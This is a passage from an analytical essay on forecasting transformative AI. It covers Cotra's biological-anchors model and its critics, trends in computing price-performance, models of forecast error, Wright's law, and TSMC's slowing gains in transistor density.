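Nobody knew H, which could be about a second if predicting text is enough, or years if the network has to learn from the outcomes of whole research projects. Cotra divided the possible values into short, medium and long horizons and added three anchors of other kinds.

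| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Most that better methods can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain over 32 years, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 100-fold |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome holds information | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 1,000-fold |
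| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these amounts is enough. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to the limits in the last column.

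On the supply side, she assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, levelling off at 10²⁴. That ceiling is 2.5 million times the 2025 figure, or about 21 doublings, so growth would continue for about fifty years. She estimated that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and expected spending to double every two years. She based the spending ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, supposing that a project might absorb 1% of the largest economy's output for five years. If a fifth of that money went to the final training run, the run could cost 1% of one year's GDP.

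The resulting median year for training to become affordable was 2052. Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the probability as 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra recognized that a working system might arrive later than affordable compute if data or testing held developers up, or earlier if they found a cheaper route. She guessed that these effects roughly cancelled, rounded the median to 2050, and considered anything from 2040 to 2080 a plausible median. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

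### How much the forecast leaned on cheaper hardware

A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how the parts interact. It assumes steady growth up to each ceiling, instead of Cotra's gradually flattening curves, and US GDP of $21 trillion in 2020, growing at 3% a year. By 2045, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2⁸ ≈ 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending has reached its ceiling of 1% of GDP, about $440 billion, which buys 4.5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Better algorithms have cut the requirement by the maximum factor of 1,000, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, so the training run has just become affordable.

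If FLOP per dollar had stayed at its 2025 level, the same $440 billion would buy only 1/170 of the compute needed. Closing that gap through economic growth of 3% a year would take more than 170 years. At their median values, only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together carry a quarter of the weight, would become affordable this century.

The blogger Nostalgebraist made this criticism early on, saying that the model did little more than assume Moore's law (by which he meant cheaper computing) would continue. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replies that a steady price trend was only one of many background assumptions, and that human-level AI now looks likely to arrive before the trend breaks. The criticism applies strongly to dates in the middle of the century but much less to the next few years, when spending has room to grow.

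Cotra called her supply-side numbers "much more tentative and unstable" than her anchors. FLOP per dollar had doubled only every three to four years between about 2008 and 2018. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes a passage in which she accepted that this recent trend probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer, through several changes of technology. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip was a large improvement on the V100.

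Her appendix listed where a 144-fold improvement over about twenty years might come from. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises the factors, which multiply together:

- more efficient transistors: 3
- chips designed for neural networks, with low-precision arithmetic and faster connections: 6
- chipmakers recovering their development costs over a longer period: 2
- buyers spreading the purchase price over a longer period of use: 2
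- economies of scale and further specialisation: 2

Transistors therefore account for only 22% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to one doubling in almost thirteen years. Two of the factors depend on slower progress, because companies keep a chip design for longer only when its successor is not much better. So Cotra's price forecast did not require Moore's law to continue at its old pace, at least for the first twenty years. The list falls somewhat short of her headline rate, since doubling every 2.5 years gives a factor of 256 over the same period. It also does not explain most of the 2.5-million-fold rise to her ceiling.

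*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* judges the 2.5-year rate too optimistic. It gives about an 80% chance that the report's hardware milestones will come too late or not at all, and predicts that prices will keep halving every three to four years or more slowly. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest that included superforecasters, people with strong forecasting track records. The median superforecaster's answers also imply a slower rate, with prices halving every 4.1 years. Over 25 years, this gives a 68-fold improvement, compared with 1,024-fold at Cotra's rate.

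So far AI hardware has improved faster than all of these rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. A reader of the critical comment had suggested this might happen because AI training benefits from specialised chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic, which makes general computing prices a poor guide to it. But three years is a short period, and price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation of chips.

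The comment's other objection has held up better. Cotra gave the required compute a distribution spanning more than twenty orders of magnitude but used single values for the growth of prices and spending, so her final distribution was too narrow. The commenter thought that including the missing uncertainty would make late dates more likely, and another reader replied that it would also make early dates more likely.

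### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) criticizes it through imaginary conversations with Moravec and Open Philanthropy about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He argued that the arrival date of AGI depends on the computing power available, the state of knowledge about how to build minds, and the computing power required at each state of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the other two, and ignorance of either makes a predicted date worthless.

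On this view, Moravec mistakenly assumed that future researchers could turn a known amount of computing power into a known result, and Cotra made the same mistake with better calculations. The brain's computation is as poor a guide to how much computation the first AGI will need as the brain's 20 watts is to how much electricity it will use. Averaging several biological estimates does not help if none of them is relevant.

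Cotra did allow for better methods, by assuming that the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, but Yudkowsky argued that a smooth halving time cannot represent the discovery of a new approach. Halving at that rate implies about a fifty-fold gain between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with fifty times the computing power should have been able to match the AI of 2021 using only the methods of 2006. He thought this absurd, because in 2006 nobody could train networks with many layers, and a larger computer would not have changed that. A halving time describes how quickly a task that can already be done comes to need less computation, and does not apply to a task for which no method works yet.

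He also expected the forecast to err by being too late. Researchers look for the cheapest route to a result, and knowledge rarely disappears, so he thought that long before 2050 they would probably find something cheaper than training a brain-sized network. He also noted that 2050 was thirty years away, the interval that the writer Charles Platt had joked AI forecasters always choose.

Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report's estimate is a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. He quotes Cotra's argument that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will probably take either that route or a cheaper one, so new approaches could only bring the date forward. Cotra had written that the model probably gave too high a probability for the near future, when other obstacles matter more, and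 too low a probability for the distant future, when researchers would have found other routes.

The bound holds only if the expensive route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that networks like GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something not far from the existing design was a strong contender, given enough compute and decades of further work.

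In response to Platt's joke, Karnofsky said that his own median was forty years and that some people who had studied the same report had medians of fifteen years or less. He also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast was impressive for such a long-range prediction, so he did not think Cotra's forecast was worse for resembling it.

Events have supported Karnofsky's view that the route works. Developers kept training larger neural networks, and the results went far beyond GPT-4. They also added new steps, especially training models to reason at length before answering, which improves results by using more compute on each question. Alexander does not consider this the kind of break with existing methods that Yudkowsky predicted. Yudkowsky was right, though, that 2050 was too late an estimate.

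His point about ignorance is harder to dismiss. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, recalls changing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. The same model can produce his date or Cotra's, depending on the values a forecaster enters. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the compute requirement was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

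As with Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, an error in the compute requirement has a small effect on the forecast date only as long as effective compute keeps growing fast. The medians of the short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 3,000. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in about six years, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in less than three and a half years.

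### What went wrong with the 2050s

Those two growth rates come from John Crox's 2025 assessment, described by Alexander, which compared the assumptions in Tom Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data and projections. Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built the model in 2023 by extending Cotra's to include AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but Crox's figure was 10.7. They came close on spending and FLOP per dollar, but left out the length of training runs, which had been increasing. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year. In Crox's figures it tripled every year, and this difference accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model,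 it gave a date of 2030.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress because researchers had been optimising for that test. Her forecast thus got hardware prices about right but missed the date by some twenty years, if current estimates hold. For this period, at least, other factors mattered more than how fast computers got cheaper.

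### Hardware in the models of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since stopped using the brain to estimate what AI requires. Its AI Futures Model predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the model uses time horizons to set the effective compute required. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasters can measure time horizons on existing systems, so the requirement is now based on AI's recent record instead of neuroscience. They still have to decide how long a horizon is enough, and affordable compute still has to grow to meet the requirement.

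In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) write that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. They multiply this by yearly growth factors of 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, and round the product, 11.25, down to tenfold growth in effective compute each year. They consider hardware perhaps the least uncertain of the three.

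On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 17% of the growth in effective compute, investment for 38% and algorithms for 45%. If hardware stopped improving and the other trends continued, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year. After a decade, however, it would be 58 times smaller than if hardware had kept improving.

Genewein and colleagues also consider what happens if investment stops growing. They estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI task would still fall at least fourfold a year, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 after ten years. If algorithms improved threefold a year and hardware didn't improve, it would cost about $17,000. Today's abilities would become cheap in either case, but training much larger models might still be too expensive for anyone.

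### When hardware is a quarter of the growth, and when it is nearly all of it

Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 measure hardware's contribution to training more directly. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the price-performance of AI chips has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Because the factors behind compute growth multiply, their logarithms add, and hardware's share of the growth is log 1.49 ÷ log 5, or 25%.

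If price-performance stopped improving and everything else continued, training compute would grow about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49) instead of 5. After five years it would be 430 times today's level instead of 3,100 times. Developers would reach 3,100 times about 20 months later than on the current trend.

This calculation is rough because the two rates cover different years, and the training figure follows a few leading models while the price figure covers all spending on AI chips. Longer training runs have also raised the total without any new hardware. Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year fits reasonably well, since 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2. The calculation also assumes that developers would keep raising their budgets at the same pace after computation per dollar stopped improving.

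Sarah Constantin's forecast shows how far growing budgets can outweigh the limits of individual chips. In *The Transistor Cliff*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, Constantin argued that transistors had less than a decade of shrinking left and that memory was falling behind processors. In her slowest scenario, the time needed to move data to and from memory limited growth in training compute to threefold by 2030, and a model worthy of the name GPT-5 arrived in 2040. By late 2026 OpenAI was selling GPT-6 models. Developers had connected far more chips, each with its own memory, so the total rate at which they could move data grew with the number of chips. Constantin had noted that rapid growth would require many more chips and far more money, which developers were willing to spend.

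Developers cannot raise budgets 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, the cost of a $1 billion training run would reach 1% of US GDP, roughly $300 billion, in under five years, and that of a $10 billion run in under three. Cotra had assumed much slower growth in spending after 2025, so spending in her model did not reach this ceiling until the early 2040s. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, at perhaps 3% a year, the same hardware trend would account for a much larger share of compute growth.

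| | Budgets grow as they do now | Budgets grow 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute if price-performance rises 1.49-fold a year | 5-fold a year, tenfold in 1.4 years | 1.5-fold a year, tenfold in 5.4 years |
| Training compute if price-performance is frozen | 3.4-fold a year, tenfold in 1.9 years | 1.03-fold a year, tenfold in 78 years |
| Hardware's share of growth | 25% | 93% |

Whether chips keep improving therefore matters little to a forecast for 2028, but a forecast for 2045 may depend on it almost entirely. Better algorithms make this difference smaller, because if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would still grow about threefold a year even if budgets and chips stayed the same. But Cotra assumed that these efficiency gains run out, and at that pace they would reach a thousandfold limit in a little over six years. Algorithmic progress may also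 slow when researchers have less new compute for experiments.

In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its model projects slower growth in compute and human research effort in later years. Each later year therefore brings a smaller advance towards the level required for the Automated Coder, and the model spreads the remaining probability over many later dates. If the Automated Coder has not arrived by the time growth slows, the group may become less certain about when it will.

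## How far an exponential trend can be trusted as a forecast

Forecasting AI more than a few years ahead requires an assumption about how fast computing will keep getting cheaper, and forecasters usually take that rate from the past. A long record makes this more reliable only if the rate stayed roughly constant throughout and its causes still operate.

### Two centuries of computing costs

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, William Nordhaus (2007) compiled prices and speeds for 253 devices, from the abacus to the computers of 2006. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one unit. He measured early machines by how fast they added and later ones by standard test programs, linking each measure to the next. To check whether errors had built up across these links, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. The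 computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's 410 billion.

Between 1850 and 2006 the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Computing per dollar grew by an average of 21% a year, but the pace varied widely. Costs hardly fell until the Second World War, and Nordhaus's statistical test dates the change in trend to 1944, when electronic computers were arriving. The decline slowed between 1975 and 1985, for reasons he could not identify, and then became faster than ever.

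Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extended the approach to 2022, using processor prices instead of the prices of whole computers. The table converts the logarithmic rates in both papers into ordinary yearly growth.

| Period | What the price covers | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Gain if that rate lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Whole machine | 0.6% | 1.06-fold |
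| 1945–1955 | Whole machine | 57% | 91-fold |
| 1955–1965 | Whole machine | 53% | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | Whole machine | 44% | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | Whole machine | 24% | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | Whole machine | 110% | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | Whole machine | 84% | 440-fold |
| 2000–2005 | Processor only | 57% | 89-fold |
| 2005–2015 | Processor only | 23% | 8-fold |
| 2015–2022 | Processor only | 3% | 1.4-fold |

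The last figure is an average of four tests with different results. On the two that measure how much work a processor completes when it runs many tasks at once, computing per dollar still grew by 10 to 12% a year after 2015. On one test of single-task speed, the cost of computing rose. Graphics chips improved faster than ordinary processors, at 21% a year.

Forecasters who extrapolated the previous decade's growth in price-performance would have made large errors in both directions. In 1975 they would have predicted a 38-fold gain over the next ten years, but the actual gain was 9-fold. In 1985 they would have predicted another 9-fold gain, which would have been too low by a factor of almost 200. Price-performance grew this unevenly even though transistor counts doubled about every two years throughout, in line with Moore's law.

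### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the size of error a forecaster should expect from extrapolating a trend. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

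The drift is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new, higher level. Fitting a straight line through the data instead assumes that the cost will return to the line.

To look τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average from the latest cost. Two sources of error then add up:

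- Future shocks accumulate. If each has a standard deviation of K, the sum of τ shocks has a variance of K²τ.
- The average of m past changes differs from the true drift by an error with a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats this error in each of τ years, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.

The result is:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

A longer record shrinks the second term but not the first. The second term is the larger one when the forecast covers a longer period than the record.

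Transistor prices illustrate the size of these errors. In Farmer and Lafond's 38 years of data, μ was −0.50, a price fall of 39% a year, and K was 0.24. For a forecast ten years ahead, the standard deviation is 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37), or about 0.86. The central forecast is a 148-fold fall in price, with a 95% range from 28-fold to 790-fold. This range is wide, but because prices fall so fast, each end is only a little over three years of progress from the central forecast.

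Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and memory chips. From each past date, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the five most recent yearly changes, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, and shrank when the forecasts used longer records. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to come in runs. Allowing for this widens the range for transistor prices to between 16-fold and 1,400-fold. Progress was also somewhat slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although few of the series were long enough to test this.

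The model does not include regime changes, which are lasting shifts in the drift. Several of the 53 technologies went through such shifts, so the measured errors already include their effect. Farmer and Lafond conclude that these shifts are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

That conclusion may be too favourable for computing. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Forecasters at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Most of the remaining series describe chemicals and cover ten to twenty years, whereas the breaks in Nordhaus's series are very large. If computing costs were as volatile as transistor prices, the error of the 1985 forecast would be between 3.7 and 4.9 standard deviations, depending on whether one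 allows for runs of good and bad years. Under the model, an error that large is almost impossible.

### Wright's law

In a trend of this kind, progress depends only on time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed that progress depends on experience instead. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20%, a product that costs $100 after 1,000 units costs $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000.

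*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested Wright's law against a constant yearly rate and four other formulas, using past data on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the constant rate was nearly as accurate because cumulative production of almost every technology had itself grown exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then the cost also falls by 20% every two years, and the data cannot show whether time or experience was responsible. Devendra Sahal had pointed out this equivalence in 1979, and it held closely across the paper's data.

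*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for 51 products. It also shows that when experience grows at a constant rate, the error formula for Wright's law becomes the same as Farmer and Lafond's. The paper's test gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

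Wright's law and extrapolation of the yearly rate give different forecasts once production stops growing at its old rate. Suppose the cumulative production of a chip has doubled every year and its price-performance has risen 1.49-fold with each doubling. Yearly production then stays at its latest level, which is half of everything made so far. After ten more years, cumulative production has grown sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings. Wright's law therefore predicts a 2.8-fold gain in price-performance, while extrapolating the yearly rate predicts a 54-fold gain.

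Forecasts of effective compute for AI usually multiply spending by hardware progress as if the two were independent. By Epoch AI's figures, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. If Wright's law is causal, some of the recent improvement in chips came from the growth in production that this spending funded, and hardware progress would also slow if budgets stopped growing.

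Lafond and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that experience alone causes costs to fall. Lower prices increase sales, so some of the correlation may exist because falling costs raise production. Firms may also do more research because they expect to sell more, and some technologies improved greatly before anyone produced them in quantity. To the extent that these explanations are right, flat production would slow progress by less than in the example.

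### Compounding a short record

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip price-performance grows by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Over ten years, the lower rate compounds to a 22-fold gain and the higher one to a 159-fold gain. If a forecast requires a hundredfold improvement, that takes nine years at the higher rate and fifteen at the lower one.

This interval is too narrow for a forecast. It comes from resampling twelve quarters of data, so it measures only the uncertainty about the average rate during those three years. In Farmer and Lafond's terms, it includes the error in the estimated drift but not future shocks. Adding shocks as large as those in transistor prices widens the ten-year range to roughly 11-fold to 270-fold.

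Neither range allows for a change in the underlying rate, yet the rate changed within the twelve quarters, from 6% a year until mid-2024 to roughly 100% a year afterwards. Such jumps are normal when products are released in generations, but three years of data cover little more than one changeover, which is not enough to show how large the next jump will be.

### Predictions of the end

Engineers have predicted the end of progress in chips many times, and Moravec treated the failure of those predictions as evidence that progress would continue. In the mid-1970s, chips held about ten thousand components, with details approaching 3 micrometres, and many articles warned that the limit was near. The details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. The articles warned that each component contained so few impurity atoms that random variation would soon make most components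 faulty. They also predicted that chips would produce too much heat, need more external connections than there was room for, and lose data to radiation.

Manufacturers overcame all of these problems. They switched to shorter-wavelength light, placed impurities more precisely, lowered voltages, and developed better heat sinks, denser pins and non-radioactive packaging. Moravec wrote that solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but engineers busy perfecting existing processes had barely noticed them. Once the need became urgent, companies paid to bring them into production.

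A second wave of warnings came in 1996, when articles in scientific magazines and national newspapers suggested that progress might end within about a decade. A new factory cost almost a billion dollars. Transistors would soon be so small that electrons would escape by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets particles cross thin barriers. Wires were crowding out components, and heat was increasing again. Moravec replied that factories were expensive because fierce competition favoured large-scale production, and that cheaper plants could make the same chips in smaller numbers at a higher unit cost. He also expected new devices, such as single-electron transistors, to replace the conventional transistor if it failed. Single-electron transistors use the wave behaviour that disrupts ordinary ones.

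Transistor counts kept rising well past the ten-year limit given in the 1996 articles. The warnings also continued. Coyle and Hampton cite four papers from 2017 to 2020 for the view that physical limits are slowing Moore's law.

These failures are a good reason to discount such warnings somewhat. People who run a manufacturing process know its present difficulties in detail but may know much less about solutions that other researchers are developing. However, a trend can end only once, and every prediction that it would end sooner will have been wrong. We would therefore expect a long list of failed predictions whether the trend has two years left or fifty.

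Some past solutions also cannot be used again. Lowering voltages eased the heat problem of the 1970s and kept helping until about 2005, when leakage prevented further cuts and clock speeds levelled off. At about that time, annual growth in computing per dollar for processors fell from 57% to 23% in Coyle and Hampton's data. The 1996 articles had thus predicted the heat problem almost to the year, though they were wrong about transistor counts. Chipmakers kept improving the silicon transistor and added more cores, and none of the new devices Moravec had mentioned took over. Whether another solution is likely depends on which improvements are still available, and the number of past solutions is weak evidence of that.

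### A shared target and a growing workforce

Moore's law also held because companies planned around it. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the computer scientist John Hennessy (2026) describes the International Roadmap for Semiconductors as a widely accepted chip development plan that lasted 25 years. The roadmap ended about ten years ago because it had become too hard to continue.

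A plan of this kind can help fulfil its own predictions. A new process node needs new lithography machines, chemicals and design software at about the same time, and each supplier has to start work years in advance. Common target dates reduce the risk that a supplier will be ready before the others and have no market for its product.

Farmer and Lafond's data contain a hint of this coordination. Across their technologies, faster improvement went with larger random shocks, and their fitted line implies a K of 0.40 for a technology that improves as fast as the transistor. The actual value was 0.24, so transistor prices fell unusually smoothly. But the evidence is weak, because the price of memory chips, which the same industry made, was about as volatile as the line implies (0.38 against 0.36). The roadmap also cannot explain why the trend began, because Moore's law was already about 25 years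 old when the roadmap started. Its main effect was probably to keep the schedule regular. Without it, forecasters have less reason to expect new nodes at even intervals, though chips may still improve.

The other human contribution was a growing research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found that keeping chip density doubling at its usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in this field has fallen by the same factor. They also found declines in the other industries and products they examined. This contradicts Kurzweil's assumption that a given amount of computing power always produces new chip-making knowledge at the same rate.

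If the research workforce stopped growing, a rough calculation suggests that each doubling of density would take longer than the last. Research effort grew 18-fold over some 45 years, while density doubled about 22 times, so each doubling took around 14% more research than the one before. With a constant number of researchers, each would take 14% longer. If the first took two years, ten doublings would take 39 years instead of 20. To complete them in 20 years, the industry would need about 3.7 times as many researchers by the end as at the start.

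## Whether transistors are still getting denser and cheaper

In late 2026 transistors are still getting smaller, but much too slowly for density to double every two years, and they have probably stopped getting cheaper. The number of transistors on a chip, the density of logic, the density of on-chip memory and the cost per transistor are changing at different rates, and people who disagree about Moore's law often have different measures in mind.

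### Transistors per chip

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years gives 54 billion for 2020, and TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* notes that Nvidia's A100 chip had that many. Six of those 24.5 doublings came from a 69-fold increase in chip area, from about 12 square millimetres for the 4004 to 826 for the A100. Chipmakers cannot repeat that increase, because a lithography machine exposes at most 858 square millimetres at a time.

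Nvidia's later chips have fallen behind the old pace. Doubling every two years from the A100 would have reached 432 billion transistors by 2026. Each large piece of silicon holds 104 billion transistors in Nvidia's Blackwell processors of 2024 and at most 168 billion in its Rubin processors of 2026, or one doubling every 3.7 years from the A100. However, Nvidia now joins two such pieces in one package and sells them as a single processor. Counted per package, Rubin has 336 billion transistors and the doubling time is 2.3 years.

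These are among the largest chips made, so they may not represent the rest of the industry. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, has worked with colleagues at MIT on a much broader collection, the Processor Database, which extends Stanford's *CPU DB* and similar efforts. *MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026) reports that MIT opened the database to the public on 17 November 2026, with data on both general-purpose processors (CPUs) and graphics chips. A month earlier, Koomey had published its central graph in *What's next for computing?* (2026), comparing the transistor counts of CPUs from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years. He concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

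The graph shows the geometric mean for each year, which describes a typical processor because a few giant chips can't dominate it. This mean can stop rising because manufacturers cannot fit more transistors on a chip, or because they are selling more small chips for laptops, so the slowdown may partly reflect what companies chose to make. The graph's single regression line covers all fifty years and averages the fast early decades with the slower recent ones, so the yearly means are a better guide to the current pace.

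A cruder dataset gives a weaker result. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated regression on Wikipedia's list of microprocessors, finds that transistor counts have doubled every 2.12 years since 1970. The doubling time is 2.08 years in the first half of the data and 2.44 in the second, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.16). Wikipedia's list favours notable chips and counts some multi-piece processors as one, both of which would hide a slowdown. Over ten years, doubling every 2.44 years gives a 17-fold increase, compared with 32-fold for doubling every two years.

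### Logic density, node by node

Because chips have reached their maximum size, the number of transistors on one piece of silicon can now grow only as fast as density. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, publishes the density gain of each new process node. Its headline figure is usually for logic, the circuits that compute, not for memory or the analogue circuits that handle signals from outside the chip.

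The table's figures for A14 (TSMC, 2025) and A13 (TSMC, 2026) come from TSMC's announcements, and those for N3E come from TSMC's description of the process. The figures for N5, N2 and A16 come from Tom's Hardware, with those for N5 taken from *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech* and those for A16 from *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). N2P is an improved version of N2. SRAM is the memory built into processors, and its density is given in megabits per square millimetre.

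| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Logic density | Speed gain at equal power, or power saving at equal speed | SRAM density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | N7 | 1.8× | up to 15%, or 30% | about 32 |
| N3E | 2023 | N5 | 1.6× | about 20%, or over 30% | about 32 |
| N2 | late 2025 | N3E | up to 1.2× | 10–15%, or 25–30% | 38 |
| A16 | 2027 | N2P | 1.07–1.10× (whole chip) | 8–10%, or 15–20% | – |
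| N2U | 2028 | N2P | 1.02–1.03× | 3–4%, or 8–10% | – |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.2× or slightly more | up to 15%, or up to 30% | 48 |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06× | – | – |
| A12 | 2029 | A16 | – | – | – |

TSMC has kept to these dates during 2026, except that it moved A16 from 2026 to 2027. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, told reporters that A16 would be ready in 2026 but that customers would not need it in volume until 2027. Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, repeated the 2028 date for A14 to investors in July. Design & Reuse's *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029* gives the same dates for A14, A13 and A12 from a company event in Munich late in the year.

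From N5 to A14, logic density will have risen by a factor of 1.6 × 1.2 × 1.23 = 2.36 in eight years. The last factor is the more exact figure that Tom's Hardware lists for A14. This is one doubling every 6.5 years, whereas doubling every two years would have multiplied density by 16.

Most of the slowdown is recent. The step from N7, which entered production in 2018, to N5 implies that transistor density doubles every 2.4 years, close to the historical pace. The step from N5 to N3E implies a doubling every 4.4 years, and the next two steps imply about nine years each. Node names make the slowdown hard to see. If "N2" and "A14" still stood for lengths of 20 and 14 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), a transistor's area would halve from one to the other, but it will shrink by only about a fifth.

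TSMC has also begun to release more nodes with smaller differences between them, so the number of new nodes is a poor measure of progress. It plans a new node every year for phones and other consumer devices, and one every two years for AI and other heavy computing. A13 is an optical shrink of A14, meaning that TSMC prints the same design about 3% smaller in each direction, which reduces its area by about 6%. Customers can move an A14 design to A13 with almost no new work, whereas moving to A14 requires new design tools and methods.

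Energy efficiency has improved somewhat faster than density. Using the midpoint of each range, a circuit moved from N5 to A14 will need about 37% of the power to run at the same speed, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency over three nodes. That is a factor of 1.4 per node, the same as the idealised gain from shrinking transistors by the traditional 30% at a fixed voltage. Dimensions now shrink by much less than 30% per node, so most of the saving must come from better transistors and circuit design.

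Each of these ratios is a manufacturer's claim about its own product, and the ratios for nodes not yet on sale are targets. They also depend on which older node is used for comparison. A14 uses up to 30% less power than N2 but up to 23% less than N2P, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on the Munich event.

### Why on-chip memory stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them hold each other in one of two states, and the other two connect the cell to the rest of the array. Processors keep data in SRAM because fetching it from separate memory chips takes longer and uses more energy. The cell works only if its transistors match closely. As transistors shrink, random differences between them grow, and some cells lose their data or fail to accept new data. Designers can save space in logic by rearranging it, but they optimised the SRAM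 cell long ago and have little room left to shrink it.

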